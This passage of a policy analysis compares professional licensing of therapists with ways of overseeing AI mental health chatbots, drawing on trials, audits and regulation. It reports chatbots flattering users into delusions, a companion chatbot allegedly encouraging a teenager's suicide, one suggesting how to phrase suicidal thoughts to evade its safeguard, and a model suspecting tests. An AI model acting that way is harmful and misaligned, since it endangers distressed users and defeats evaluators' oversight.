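The best test of licensing would compare similar places with and without it. Colorado came close to providing one, because for years it let unlicensed people practise psychotherapy but kept the power to stop them. A 1998 bill in the Colorado General Assembly provided for a state grievance board that could discipline them. The Colorado Division of Registrations' *Database Application for Unlicensed Psychotherapists* (2010) required them to report their education and therapeutic approach and to submit the disclosure statement they used with clients. The statute in FindLaw's *Database of unlicensed psychotherapists* also requires an examination on the law and forbids anyone to present a listing in the database as the state's endorsement. The board could suspend or revoke a listing, much as it could a licence.

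Colorado made counsellors on its register accountable to a state board without requiring professional training. A lay counsellor from a programme like the one in Goa could have joined the register and worked openly in Denver.

In 2020 Colorado stopped adding people to the register. Those already on it could continue practicing, but the state changed their title from "registered" to "unlicensed" psychotherapist, according to the Colorado Division of Professions and Occupations' *New Law Affects Registered Psychotherapists*. The new title suggests that legislators worried that clients would mistake registration for a qualification. A bill to make registered psychotherapists keep their skills up to date had failed the year before, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 19-1019 Final Fiscal Note* (2019).

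The published complaint figures don't show whether unlicensed therapists were more dangerous than licensed ones. Colorado received an average of 745 complaints a year about mental health professionals and dismissed 549 of them, or 74%, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff (2019). That total combines six boards, five of which dealt with psychologists, social workers, counsellors, family therapists and addiction counsellors, so it gives no separate figure for unlicensed therapists. Even a separate figure could mislead, because unlicensed therapists may have seen fewer clients or less severely ill ones, and their clients may not have known that they could complain.

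Comparing Colorado before and after 2020 would also be difficult. The pandemic began that year, and the existing unlicensed therapists kept working, so any effect of the closure would appear only gradually as they retired.

### Britain's voluntary registers

Anyone in Britain can offer counselling, even without training, as the Professional Standards Authority warns in its *Look Before You Book* campaign. The law does not protect the titles "psychotherapist" or "counsellor". It does regulate psychologists, and their regulator can strike them off.

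Psychotherapists and counsellors can join voluntary registers instead. The Professional Standards Authority (2026), which oversees health regulators, has accredited 14 registers of mental health practitioners with more than 80,000 members in total. The registers must check members' training and run a complaints process. But a therapist can leave a register before an investigation finishes, and one who is removed can still practise privately.

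Some practitioners keep working after they are removed from a register. The UK Council for Psychotherapy (UKCP), which runs one of the registers, looked at 30 practitioners removed between 2023 and 2025 and found 21 still working in mental healthcare in some capacity. An earlier search by the Unsafe Spaces Campaign found that nearly one in four therapists struck off by two of the largest bodies appeared to be still practising. The UKCP figure could include people in jobs without clients, which may explain part of the gap. Neither figure measures how many of these people harmed anyone afterwards.

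In November 2026 an independent commission set up by the professional bodies recommended statutory regulation, according to UKCP's *Commission report sets out roadmap for the future of counselling and psychotherapy*. Like the Californian associations that backed SB 903, registered therapists stand to gain from such a law. The government, however, had said in March that it had no current plans to extend regulation, according to EconoTimes' *The Guardian Reports UK Commission Call for Statutory Regulation* (2026).

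Protecting the titles might achieve less than the commission hopes. NCPS, a counselling body that defends the voluntary system, points out that an unregulated practitioner could switch to the title "wellbeing coach". To prevent that, the law would have to restrict the activity as well as the title, which would raise the same problem of definition that Illinois has with pastors and peer supporters.

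Britain's experience is good evidence that removal from a voluntary register is weak protection. It doesn't show that British clients suffer more harm than American ones, because nobody has measured harm the same way in both countries. It might be fairer to compare British psychologists with British psychotherapists, who do similar work in the same health system under different rules. Statutory regulation can also be slow. In June 2024 the HCPTS, the tribunal service for psychologists and several other professions, struck off a psychologist in a case about conduct alleged to have begun in 2016.

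### What economists have found

Economists have studied licensing in many occupations, usually by comparing states with stricter and looser rules. A 2015 review by the White House and two federal departments, *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers*, found that stricter licensing was usually associated with higher prices, but with better quality in only two of 12 studies.

Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes? The Case of Dentistry*, examined the teeth of new Air Force recruits. Recruits from states with stricter dental licensing had no better dental health, although dentists there charged more. Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, studied states that let nurse practitioners work more independently of doctors. The price of a routine child health examination fell, and the researchers found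 no change in infant mortality or malpractice premiums.

The best evidence for licensing comes from midwifery. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown et al., 2020) used the staggered introduction of American midwifery laws between 1900 and 1940, and found that requiring a licence reduced maternal deaths by about 7%.

These results can be reconciled by considering how much training each group already had. Some early midwives had none, and a basic standard of hygiene could save a mother's life. The dentists and nurse practitioners had all trained for years, so those studies tested whether tighter rules would help when practitioners were already competent. They don't show that a basic standard is unnecessary.

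None of this research concerns psychotherapy. By analogy, though, a basic test of whether a helper says dangerous things to a suicidal person could prevent a lot of harm, while two more years of graduate school might prevent very little. EQUIP's role plays, which revealed harmful behaviour in health workers, also suggest this.

Licensing can also harm people who never see a licensed practitioner. Carroll and Gaston found in 1981 that states with fewer electricians per person had more accidental electrocutions, perhaps because more people did their own wiring. This is only a correlation from outside health care, but something similar could happen if strict rules on therapy apps left people with general chatbots.

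### Two readings of the same figures

Critics of licensing argue that boards act late and rarely. They can point to the 441 days in California, the absence of restitution and the psychiatrist who kept his licence for years after his patient's treatment ended. In their view, the public believes that someone is watching therapists, but boards mostly wait for complaints. A client who is ashamed, very ill or still attached to an abusive therapist may never file one.

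Defenders of licensing reply that complaint figures don't measure most of what it does. California denied 46 applications in 2024–25, and failure rates on its examinations ranged from 15% to 31%. Many who failed will pass later, but some unsuitable people may never apply because they expect a background check. A therapist tempted to exploit a client may decide not to because a complaint could end her career. If licensing deterred half of all misconduct, a board would receive fewer complaints and therefore look less active.

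Licensing boards also police people without licences. In figures from the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board (2025), 31 of 217 cases involved an unlicensed person.

Licensing plausibly deters misconduct without leaving a trace, but the same argument could be used to defend a useless board. Researchers could test for deterrence by surveying random samples of clients about specific kinds of misconduct in states with strong and weak enforcement. Without such surveys, nobody can say how much misconduct licensing prevents.

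Defenders of licensing have a stronger argument about lay programmes. The organisation running one can dismiss a counsellor who abuses a patient, but it usually has no public duty to investigate, publish the result or warn the counsellor's next employer. It may even want to keep the matter quiet to protect its funding. Police and courts can still act on crimes and injuries, but much professional misconduct involves neither. Close supervision makes a bad session easier to catch, but it doesn't replace an outside body that hears patients' complaints about the programme itself.

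### Which functions could a company carry?

Nearly everything a licence does can be separated from the person who holds it. For example, UKCP notes that British law reserves both titles and certain work for opticians, but only the title for architects. States already regulate businesses as well as individuals. The Colorado Office of Policy, Research and Regulatory Reform explains that businesses may have to employ qualified practitioners for certain duties, carry insurance, submit regular reports and allow inspections.

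| Function | For a therapist | For an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Degree, supervised hours, examinations | Tests of each version before release |
| Duty | Reasonable care and confidentiality | The company can owe both; a model can't |
| Complaint | A board investigates one person's conduct | An outside body examines transcripts and looks for the same fault elsewhere |
| Removal | The therapist must stop practising | The company must withdraw the version or the whole service |

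The company would have to repeat the entry test whenever it changed the model. Insurance would matter more for the duty of care than a promise to behave well. The company could also be required to post a surety bond, under which a third party pays if the company fails to meet its obligations. The bond could provide the compensation that California's board did not order for any client.

A complaints body might work better for software than for people. Complaints about therapists often come down to one person's word against another's, whereas a company can keep an exact record of a chatbot's conversations. An investigator who found one dangerous reply could search for similar ones and warn the users who received them. These searches would require strict privacy rules, and the body could not wait for complaints before starting them, because a user whose chatbot has encouraged a delusion may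 think the conversations are going very well. Some misconduct that boards handle, such as drinking at work, would disappear, but boards would also have to look for faults that human therapists have less opportunity to commit, such as designing a service to keep lonely people talking.

Removing an AI model from use would be faster and more complete than striking off a therapist, since one order could stop every copy. It would also cut off every user at once, including some in the middle of a crisis, so a regulator might hesitate unless the company had already arranged other support for them. The company could also release a nearly identical model under a new name, just as a struck-off British therapist can become a wellbeing coach. To prevent this, the order would have to cover the company and any close successor to the product.

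Personal deterrence is the hardest function of licensing to transfer to an AI service. A therapist who loses her licence loses her livelihood, while a large company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. A legislature could make a named executive answerable for the service's safety and liable to be banned from the industry for concealing harm. The executive wouldn't need to be a therapist, but would need the authority to switch the service off.

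## Does an AI system behave like a supervised lay counsellor?

A chatbot can't safely be assumed to perform as well in later sessions as it does in a role play, or to remember a correction, though programmes that supervise lay counsellors assume both of their counsellors. Trials show that chatbots can reduce symptoms, but most of the larger trials tested a chatbot and its human monitors together.

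### Therabot and its minders

A team at Dartmouth College built Therabot to treat depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Therabot's published trial was the first to report clinical benefits from a generative AI mental health chatbot, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). For that trial, reported in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults through Meta advertisements. Each had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or was at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to four weeks of Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

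Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that symptoms among Therabot users fell by about 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorders. These are before-and-after figures, and people on the waiting list improved too. At four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points without it, so the chatbot accounts for a little over half of its users' improvement. That is still a large effect for a talking treatment, though treatments tend to look more effective when researchers compare them with a waiting list.

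The monitoring was unusually close. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist on the team, personally monitored all the messages, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*. Separate software checked for signs of danger. When it found any, a button flashed on the user's screen with links to emergency services and two crisis lines, and a member of the care team phoned or texted the user to assess the risk. Therabot meanwhile kept talking with the user, even if the user ignored the button and the calls. Jacobson thought cutting off someone who was still willing to talk could do serious harm.

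Staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and another 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from Therabot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*. Such a reply might, for example, have contained medical advice.

Thirteen corrections among 106 users is about one for every eight people. At that rate, a service with a million users would need more than 120,000 corrections. Nobody knows what would have happened to the people staff phoned if staff had not phoned them. Therabot was supervised far more closely than even Goa's lay counsellors, so a company that cites this trial to support an unmonitored app is citing evidence about a different service. Digital Health Insights quoted Heinz as saying that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".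 Models have improved since then, but his trial did not test one working without supervision.

### Later trials of generative chatbots

In 2025, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks of Kai, an AI platform that works through ordinary messaging apps, to weekly group therapy with human therapists, or to a waiting list (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*). Anxiety fell by about 2.2 points more with Kai than in either other group, on a scale from 0 to 21. Depression fell by 2 points more with Kai than on the waiting list. Post-traumatic symptoms did not differ between the groups.

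*Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that licensed psychologists led the therapy groups. Kai seems to have treated anxiety better than these groups did, but they are a weak standard because they did no better than the waiting list on that measure. The lead researcher is also chief psychologist at Kai's developer. *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, in Psychiatric News, notes that students rated their own symptoms and that about 35% of each group had dropped out by the three-month follow-up. Kai also had a human support team available around the clock and alerted it to signs of acute distress, according to EurekAlert!.

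*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports the largest trial, which involved 1,964 distressed women in Mexico. Half got free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI agent trained in CBT techniques with a mood diary and guided exercises, and the other half had to wait six months. Access improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, and the benefit largely lasted even though only about one woman in ten was still using the app by the end. The effect is close to the 0.32 that Karyotaki and colleagues found for depression after treatment by non-specialists, although the women in Mexico had volunteered for an app and the comparison group got nothing from the researchers.

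The two trials had conflicting results on whether AI displaces human care. Women with access to Mindsurf were 35% more likely than those without it to have seen a therapist in the past month, whereas Kai's users became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. The Mexican women's behaviour is probably better evidence than the Israeli students' stated intentions, but access to therapists also differs between the two countries.

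Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested whether a purpose-built therapy app does better than ChatGPT. For three weeks, 147 participants used ChatMind (which follows a structured method called solution-focused therapy), ChatGPT, or neither. Both chatbots reduced depression by nearly half a standard deviation compared with no treatment, and the difference between them was negligible. The groups were too small to establish that the two are equally good, but the results provide no evidence that ChatMind's method added a benefit.

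The least encouraging of the bigger trials tested a maternal health chatbot. Yesil Science's *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (2026) reports that researchers recruited 400 people from racial and ethnic minorities who were pregnant or had a young baby, and randomly assigned half to the chatbot and half to a monthly children's book. A year later, the groups' depression scores differed by 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from about 1 point better to 0.6 points worse with the chatbot.

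| Chatbot and participants | Compared with | Effect on symptoms | Harm recorded | Human monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot, 210 adults | Waiting list | Depression fell by 6.1 points, against 2.6 | 15 contacts over safety and 13 to correct the chatbot | A researcher monitored all messages; staff phoned people at risk |
| Kai, 995 students | Group therapy; waiting list | Less anxiety than both; less depression than the waiting list | The abstract gives no count | Support team on call at all hours |
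| Mindsurf, 1,964 women | Access six months later | Mental health 0.29 standard deviations better | Severe depression 27% less common with the app, severe anxiety 14% | Professionals read some conversations; software flags acute distress for follow-up |
| ChatMind, 147 adults | ChatGPT; no treatment | Less depression with both chatbots | No adverse events reported | Software sent users in crisis to helplines |
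| Maternal health chatbot, 400 people | Monthly children's books | No difference after a year | More pregnancy complications in one analysis but not in another | Not mentioned in Yesil Science's account |

Smaller trials have mostly found little effect on symptoms. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) compared an AI tool for practising mindfulness with a general chatbot and a web page among 45 students, and found larger differences in how much they used each one than in how they felt. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with an app improved slightly in well-being but not significantly in depression or anxiety. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* found no difference between the groups in a pilot with 30 participants. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* tested Wysa, which may rely largely on scripted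 replies, with 76 patients waiting for therapy in London. Their depression scores changed by 2.62 points, compared with 2.59 for patients without the app.

Two trials suggest that an AI system's manner matters. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) found that an app kept people more engaged with CBT than static workbooks did. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) divided 60 Afghan women between GPT-4, GPT-4 with instructions to listen empathetically, and a waiting list. Anxiety and depression fell further when the chatbot's language matched the woman's more closely. This is a correlation, and women who were already improving may have been easier to match.

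Yesil Science's *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 such trials, which found a modest benefit of 0.21 standard deviations for depression (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41). A more cautious calculation widened that interval to include zero, and 14 of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias. A separate analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found a benefit of 0.40 for depression and practically none for anxiety. The figure for lay treatment lies between the two depression figures. It is therefore plausible that a chatbot improves symptoms about as much as a lay programme on average, but nobody seems to have randomized patients between them.

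### Harm in the chatbot trials

Chatbot trials record harm about as patchily as trials of lay counselling do. Kuta and colleagues report no adverse events among the 104 people who used a chatbot, but the true rate could still be almost 3% by the rule of three. The trial also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment.

Mindsurf's results are more reassuring, because access to the app cut severe depression by 2.7 percentage points, or about 27 women in a group of 980. But Angelucci and colleagues could not see what the app told anyone, and some women may have gotten worse even though the total fell. The reduction would be the same whether the app helped 27 women and harmed none or helped 40 and harmed 13.

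Some developers have measured their alarm systems instead. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found none that required them to contact the user. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, studied a chatbot called Clare. Staff reviewed its transcripts twice a week, so if the software missed a warning sign, they might not have seen it for several days. The study did not measure how often the software missed one. Prompt review of alerts is useful, but it cannot identify suicidal users who never trigger an alert.

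There is also no agreed baseline rate of adverse events in therapy with people. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) reports estimates from 3% to over 50%, depending on the definition. Utah's safety policy defence calls for a company to test whether its chatbot poses more risk than a licensed therapist, and a company could pass by choosing a definition that favours its chatbot.

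### How clinicians rate AI replies

Trials reveal little about how AI systems handle the rare messages that matter most, so researchers also show the systems difficult messages and ask clinicians to judge the replies. Two studies from 2025 identified failures that later tests have tried to measure. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al.) found that language models sometimes encouraged delusional thinking, probably because they tend to agree with the user. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar et al.) drew on work with psychologists and peer counsellors to describe 15 ethical risks, including reinforcing false beliefs, feigning empathy and handling crises badly.

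SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review of 119 publications that listed 22 types of harm from chatbots. The review concluded that it is still unclear how often faults such as excessive agreement occur and how they affect users.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four published safety tests, run on general models and on a purpose-built system from Slingshot AI, the maker of the Ash app. Some of the tests are designed to trick a system into giving harmful answers.

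| Subject of the test | General models: harmful replies | Purpose-built system: harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 29% to 54% | 0.4% to 11% |
| Eating disorders | 54% | 8% |
| Substance use | 45% | 10% |

The prompts were partly designed to provoke failure, so the 54% rate does not mean that half of ordinary users got harmful advice. Developers have also released newer general models since January. The gap between the columns is more informative than the rates themselves, and it suggests that designing a system for this use makes a large difference, though four of the six researchers worked for Slingshot AI.

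The same team then audited 20,000 real conversations with the purpose-built system. Clinicians found no case in which a user at risk of suicide failed to get crisis resources, but they found three mentions of self-harm that the system had missed. Stamatis and colleagues treat the resulting failure rate of 0.38% as a lower bound. That rate compares well with the helpers in Zurich, about half of whom never asked the actor about risk or protective factors, though the comparison favours the software because displaying a hotline number is much easier than finding out whether someone has a plan.

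Ratings of whole sessions show a different weakness. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that scored an AI's sessions on a scale designed for human therapists. The AI did well on empathy but was inconsistent at adapting CBT techniques to the client. Lay workers seem to have the opposite problem, often departing from the manual to deal with a client's practical problems.

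Clinicians can read only so many transcripts, so researchers are training software to grade them. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an automated suicide-safety test called VERA-MH against clinicians' ratings of simulated conversations. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports a similar check of automated grading for replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Automated grading would let a developer retest every new version. But it would pass dangerous replies if the grader missed the same dangers as the chatbot, which could well happen when the grader is also a language model.

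### A death and a lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide. The lawsuit over his death names Character Technologies, Google, its parent company Alphabet and the two creators of Character.AI. It alleges that a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones* emotionally manipulated him and encouraged him to kill himself. In May 2025 the judge rejected the defendants' argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's messages, according to Hepburn. The ruling did not decide whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death or whether the company was negligent.

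Even if every allegation is true, the case concerns a companion character with no treatment protocol and no clinician reading the conversation. It is a strong reason to ask what such products do when a child talks about dying. It can't show how often they do harm, because a lawsuit covers one case and doesn't establish how many people used the products.

Character.AI later introduced stricter rules that stop a conversation when a user mentions suicide. In June 2025 Hepburn tested them with a sentence from Therabot's crisis examples, about feeling overwhelmed and having "thoughts of not wanting to be here". It did not trigger the safeguard, which seemed to respond to particular words. When she asked about the safeguard, the chatbot suggested phrasing such thoughts differently to avoid triggering it. A lay counsellor who told a client how to avoid the suicide procedure would soon lose the job.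 However, this was only one journalist's test of one version.

### Following the manual, every night

Software has some advantages over a lay counsellor. In Jacobs and colleagues' study, crowded waiting rooms kept South African counsellors from their supervision, a problem an app does not have. An app can also deliver the fortieth session of the day to the same standard as the first, and it can do so at midnight, when counsellors are usually asleep.

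Developers can also train an AI system to follow a therapy manual. *TherapyGym* (2026) had models practise on simulated patients and rewarded them for safe replies and for good scores on a standard rating scale for cognitive therapy. Experts' average ratings rose from 0.15 to 0.57. Every copy of a model benefits from one round of training, whereas each new lay counsellor has to be trained individually.

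However, AI systems imitate a therapist's language more easily than a therapist's methods. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) describes a comparison of real and artificial dialogues from prolonged exposure, a trauma treatment in which patients deliberately revisit frightening memories. The two were almost equally readable, but they differed significantly in how the therapist monitored distress and structured the session. The paper also argues that general safety training can get in the way of treatment. A model that has learned to soothe anyone who sounds upset may interrupt a patient just when the treatment manual requires her to stay with the memory. Unlike a lay counsellor, who learns one set of rules for one treatment, a chatbot built on a general model is also subject to rules that its developer wrote for all users.

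### Long conversations and easy agreement

A patient seeing a lay counsellor in Goa would normally have at most eight 40-minute sessions, or less than five and a half hours in total. Between sessions she has a week to test what she heard against her daily life, and the counsellor can ask someone else about her. A chatbot imposes no such gaps, so a user can spend more time talking to it in one long night than the patient spends with her counsellor over the whole course.

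*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that much of the risk lies in the way a minority of users drift, over days or weeks, towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. A user may lose sleep, withdraw from friends and come to depend on the chatbot without ever getting a reply that a clinician would mark as unsafe. Most safety tests would miss this because they score the last message of a script that runs for only a few turns. The paper is a viewpoint, so it offers an explanation for reported cases but does not measure how many there are.

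The explanation fits how a language model works. The model writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, so a user's beliefs become part of the material it works from. Suppose a man says that his neighbours are filming him. A sympathetic reply about how frightening that must feel is good counselling. Two hundred messages later, the model has treated the cameras as real in so many sympathetic replies that questioning whether they exist would seem out of place. Lay counsellors can also be too agreeable, but they have a supervisor who hears about the case each week and has not been agreeing with the client.

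The trials offer little reassurance about this, because their participants used the chatbots lightly. Women with access to Mindsurf averaged 242 minutes of use over six months, roughly the length of a short course with a lay counsellor. We can't assume that good results from such light use would hold for someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day. Users' own opinions aren't enough to answer the question either. Participants in the Therabot trial rated their bond with the chatbot as comparable to one with a human therapist, but users might well say the same of a chatbot that flatters them.

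### Updates and repeated faults

A counsellor who passes a test in March is much the same person in June, but an AI system may have changed. According to Hepburn, ChatGPT and Claude appeared to change how they answered people in crisis between April and June 2025, and began asking follow-up questions as well as giving a hotline number. This was probably an improvement, but an update could as easily make the answers worse. Any role play from April would have tested behaviour that had since changed.

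The model can even change in the middle of a conversation. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, the app switched people on ChatGPT's free tier to a smaller model once they reached their message limit. Users who talk longest are the most likely to reach such a limit.

Chatbots also differ from lay counsellors in how they are corrected. If a supervisor tells a lay counsellor never to advise clients to stop their medication, the counsellor will probably remember it with the next client. Telling a chatbot the same thing in one conversation normally doesn't change its replies to the next user. The developer has to change the system, which can fix the fault for every user at once but may also alter replies that were fine before.

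Shared faults change how harm is distributed more than they change the average amount. Suppose each of 1,000 counsellors independently has a 1% chance of giving that bad advice about tablets. About ten of them will give it, and the clients of the other 990 will be safe from it. If a single model with the same 1% chance of the fault replaces all 1,000, the expected number of people harmed is identical. But there is a 99% chance that nobody gets the advice and a 1% chance that every client who raises the subject does. A small trial of the faulty version would find the problem quickly if clients often raised the subject. But if the fault appeared in only one in 10,000 conversations, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it, by the rule of three. A service with millions of users has that many conversations to read, which no lay programme does.

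### When the model suspects a test

The Zurich helpers knew that their suicidal client was an actor, and many still failed to ask the right questions. The test was useful because being watched doesn't give people the skill to assess suicide risk.

A language model may behave differently depending on the situation it infers. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one evaluation. Those tests concerned the model's general conduct, not counselling, and they don't show that it treats real distressed users worse. But a perfect score in a test with an actor's script now shows mainly that the system can respond well. Only real conversations can show whether it does so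 late at night with someone who rambles, misspells words and has been typing for hours.

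## What each oversight structure would do with the same AI service

What happens after a user tells an AI app about suicidal thoughts depends on who oversees the app. Suppose a woman with moderate depression is in the third week of a six-week course of behavioural activation with an app. Late one evening, she writes that she skipped her walk and that her sister would be better off without her. The app asks whether she is thinking about suicide. She says she sometimes thinks about it but has no plan, and the app gives her the number of a crisis line.

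| | Licensed professional responsible for each case | Supervision like a lay counsellor's | Product approval with harm reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the message | Her therapist | A trained non-specialist on duty, with a specialist to call on | Possibly nobody |
| How soon | When the therapist next checks, unless the app sends an alert | Straight after the session, or during it if she has a plan | The company may hear only after serious harm |
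| What they may do | Assess her fully, change the treatment, refer her, call emergency services | Ask set questions, agree a safety plan, check on her daily, refer her | Correct or withdraw the product |
| Who answers for a mistake | The therapist, to her board and in court | The organisation running the service, and perhaps the supervising specialist | The company, to the regulator and in court |

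The Illinois act would forbid this conversation, so the licensed version here is based on a rule closer to California's vetoed bill, with a therapist reviewing what the app does.

### Who would read her message

The woman's therapist could do the most for her, because the therapist knows her history and can reconsider the whole treatment, but the therapist is probably asleep at that hour. *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* (Cross, Titov and colleagues, 2026) lists accountability among the functions that will remain with therapists as AI takes on others.

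Patients who have a responsible clinician may still wait hours for a reply. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, studied a large US telehealth provider whose patients could message their own clinicians but waited more than nine hours on average for a reply. The provider then introduced software that sent possible crisis messages to a team of crisis specialists, and these messages typically reached a specialist within 8 to 13 minutes. The alerts and the on-duty team produced the improvement, and a service without licensed therapists could have both.

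Guided online therapy also takes a lot of therapists' time. Each patient needs about 20 minutes of written feedback a week, according to *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*. A therapist who spent a 40-hour week only on feedback could cover 120 patients, so a service with a million users would need more than 8,300 therapists.

The therapist can act only on what she knows. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, about her suicidal thoughts and later died by suicide. If the woman in the example knows that her therapist reads the app's transcripts, she may confide any suicidal thoughts to a different chatbot.

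*A suicide safety protocol with vulnerable populations with chronic physical health conditions* (Sardana, Oo and colleagues, 2026) describes the best model for the supervised version. Non-specialists in northern Thailand used the protocol with displaced people from Myanmar who had diabetes or high blood pressure. At every session, the counsellor asks about suicidal thoughts, and asks anyone who reports them four more questions. Thoughts alone count as low risk, a plan makes the risk medium, and a plan with the means to carry it out makes it high. The counsellor calls a supervisor after the session if the risk is low, or while the client is still there if it is medium or high.

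The counsellor and client then spend 20 to 30 minutes on a safety plan, which may include asking a relative to keep watch. The counsellor records the result within 24 hours, and clients at raised risk get daily checks. One 66-year-old widow at high risk received calls twice a day while her daughter watched over her, and within a week her risk had fallen to low. Her case is evidence that non-specialists can carry out these steps. Because Sardana and colleagues chose it as an illustration and had no comparison group, it is not evidence that the steps prevent suicides.

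Under this protocol the counsellor asks everyone, so nobody has to notice a hint about a sister. An app could also ask at every session, but its staff would still need limits on what they do with the answer. Lay counsellors who treat refugee youth, for example, ask about suicide but leave the full risk assessment to specialist services, according to *Readiness of Allied Professionals to Join the Mental Health Workforce*.

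Non-specialists can respond quickly when software alerts them. Shukla, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, analysed a year of chats on Supportiv, an anonymous service where small groups of people support one another. Trained moderators without clinical qualifications run the groups while software scans for suicidal language. For users found to be at active risk, moderators began the standard questions an average of 71 seconds after the alert. They then sent these users to a page of crisis services, but the researchers did not report how many users contacted one. All the researchers work or have worked for Supportiv.

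Under product approval, the app would have passed tests on messages like the woman's, but a person might never read hers. If she later harmed herself and someone connected it with the app, the company would have to report it. The report would come too late to help her but might protect others. If an update had made the app worse at recognising indirect hints, reports from many users could reveal the pattern, whereas one therapist would see only a single incident.

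A company can also choose to review messages itself. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative. When software detects a serious risk of self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, with a target of one hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message suggesting that they check in. But according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), users have to find the feature in the settings, and the company alerts no one if they haven't set it up beforehand. A colleague of the reporter opened a new account in September 2026 and saw no mention of it.

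A regulator could make human review a condition of approval. The woman's message would then reach somebody, and the company would have to pay for the reviewers.

### How many reviewers a million conversations need

Suppose the service handles one million conversations a week and 0.2% of them, or 2,000, involve acute risk. If its detection software catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise 11,880 alerts a week, 1,900 correct and 9,980 false, and miss 100 acute-risk conversations.

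If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert, the alerts take 990 hours a week, or about 25 full-time reviewers working 40 hours each. Reading every conversation at the same speed would take about 2,080 reviewers. Detection software therefore makes human review affordable. Five out of six alerts are still false, because people who are not in danger far outnumber those who are.

Published figures can replace some of these assumptions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. On Supportiv, 1.21% of visits involved active risk. A therapy app's rate might be closer to Supportiv's, because people open the app when they are distressed. The table treats each user or visit as one conversation.

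| Assumptions | Conversations with acute risk | Missed | Alerts | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% at risk; software catches 95% and wrongly flags 1% | 2,000 | 100 | 11,880 | 25 |
| ChatGPT's rate of risk (0.15%), same software | 1,500 | 75 | 11,410 | 24 |
| Supportiv's rate of active risk (1.21%), same software | 12,100 | 605 | 21,374 | 45 |
| 0.2% at risk; Supportiv's software (catches 87.5%, wrongly flags 9.5%) | 2,000 | 250 | 96,560 | 201 |
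| 0.2% at risk; the telehealth provider's software (catches 97.5%, wrongly flags 0.6%) | 2,000 | 50 | 7,938 | 17 |

Staffing depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the rate of risk. With the same users, the two real systems would need 17 and 201 reviewers. The comparison is rough because the telehealth software classified single messages to clinicians, and its 0.6% false-alarm rate is from its worst day. Shukla and colleagues measured Supportiv's software against the moderators' own judgement, so their figures leave out any danger that both missed.

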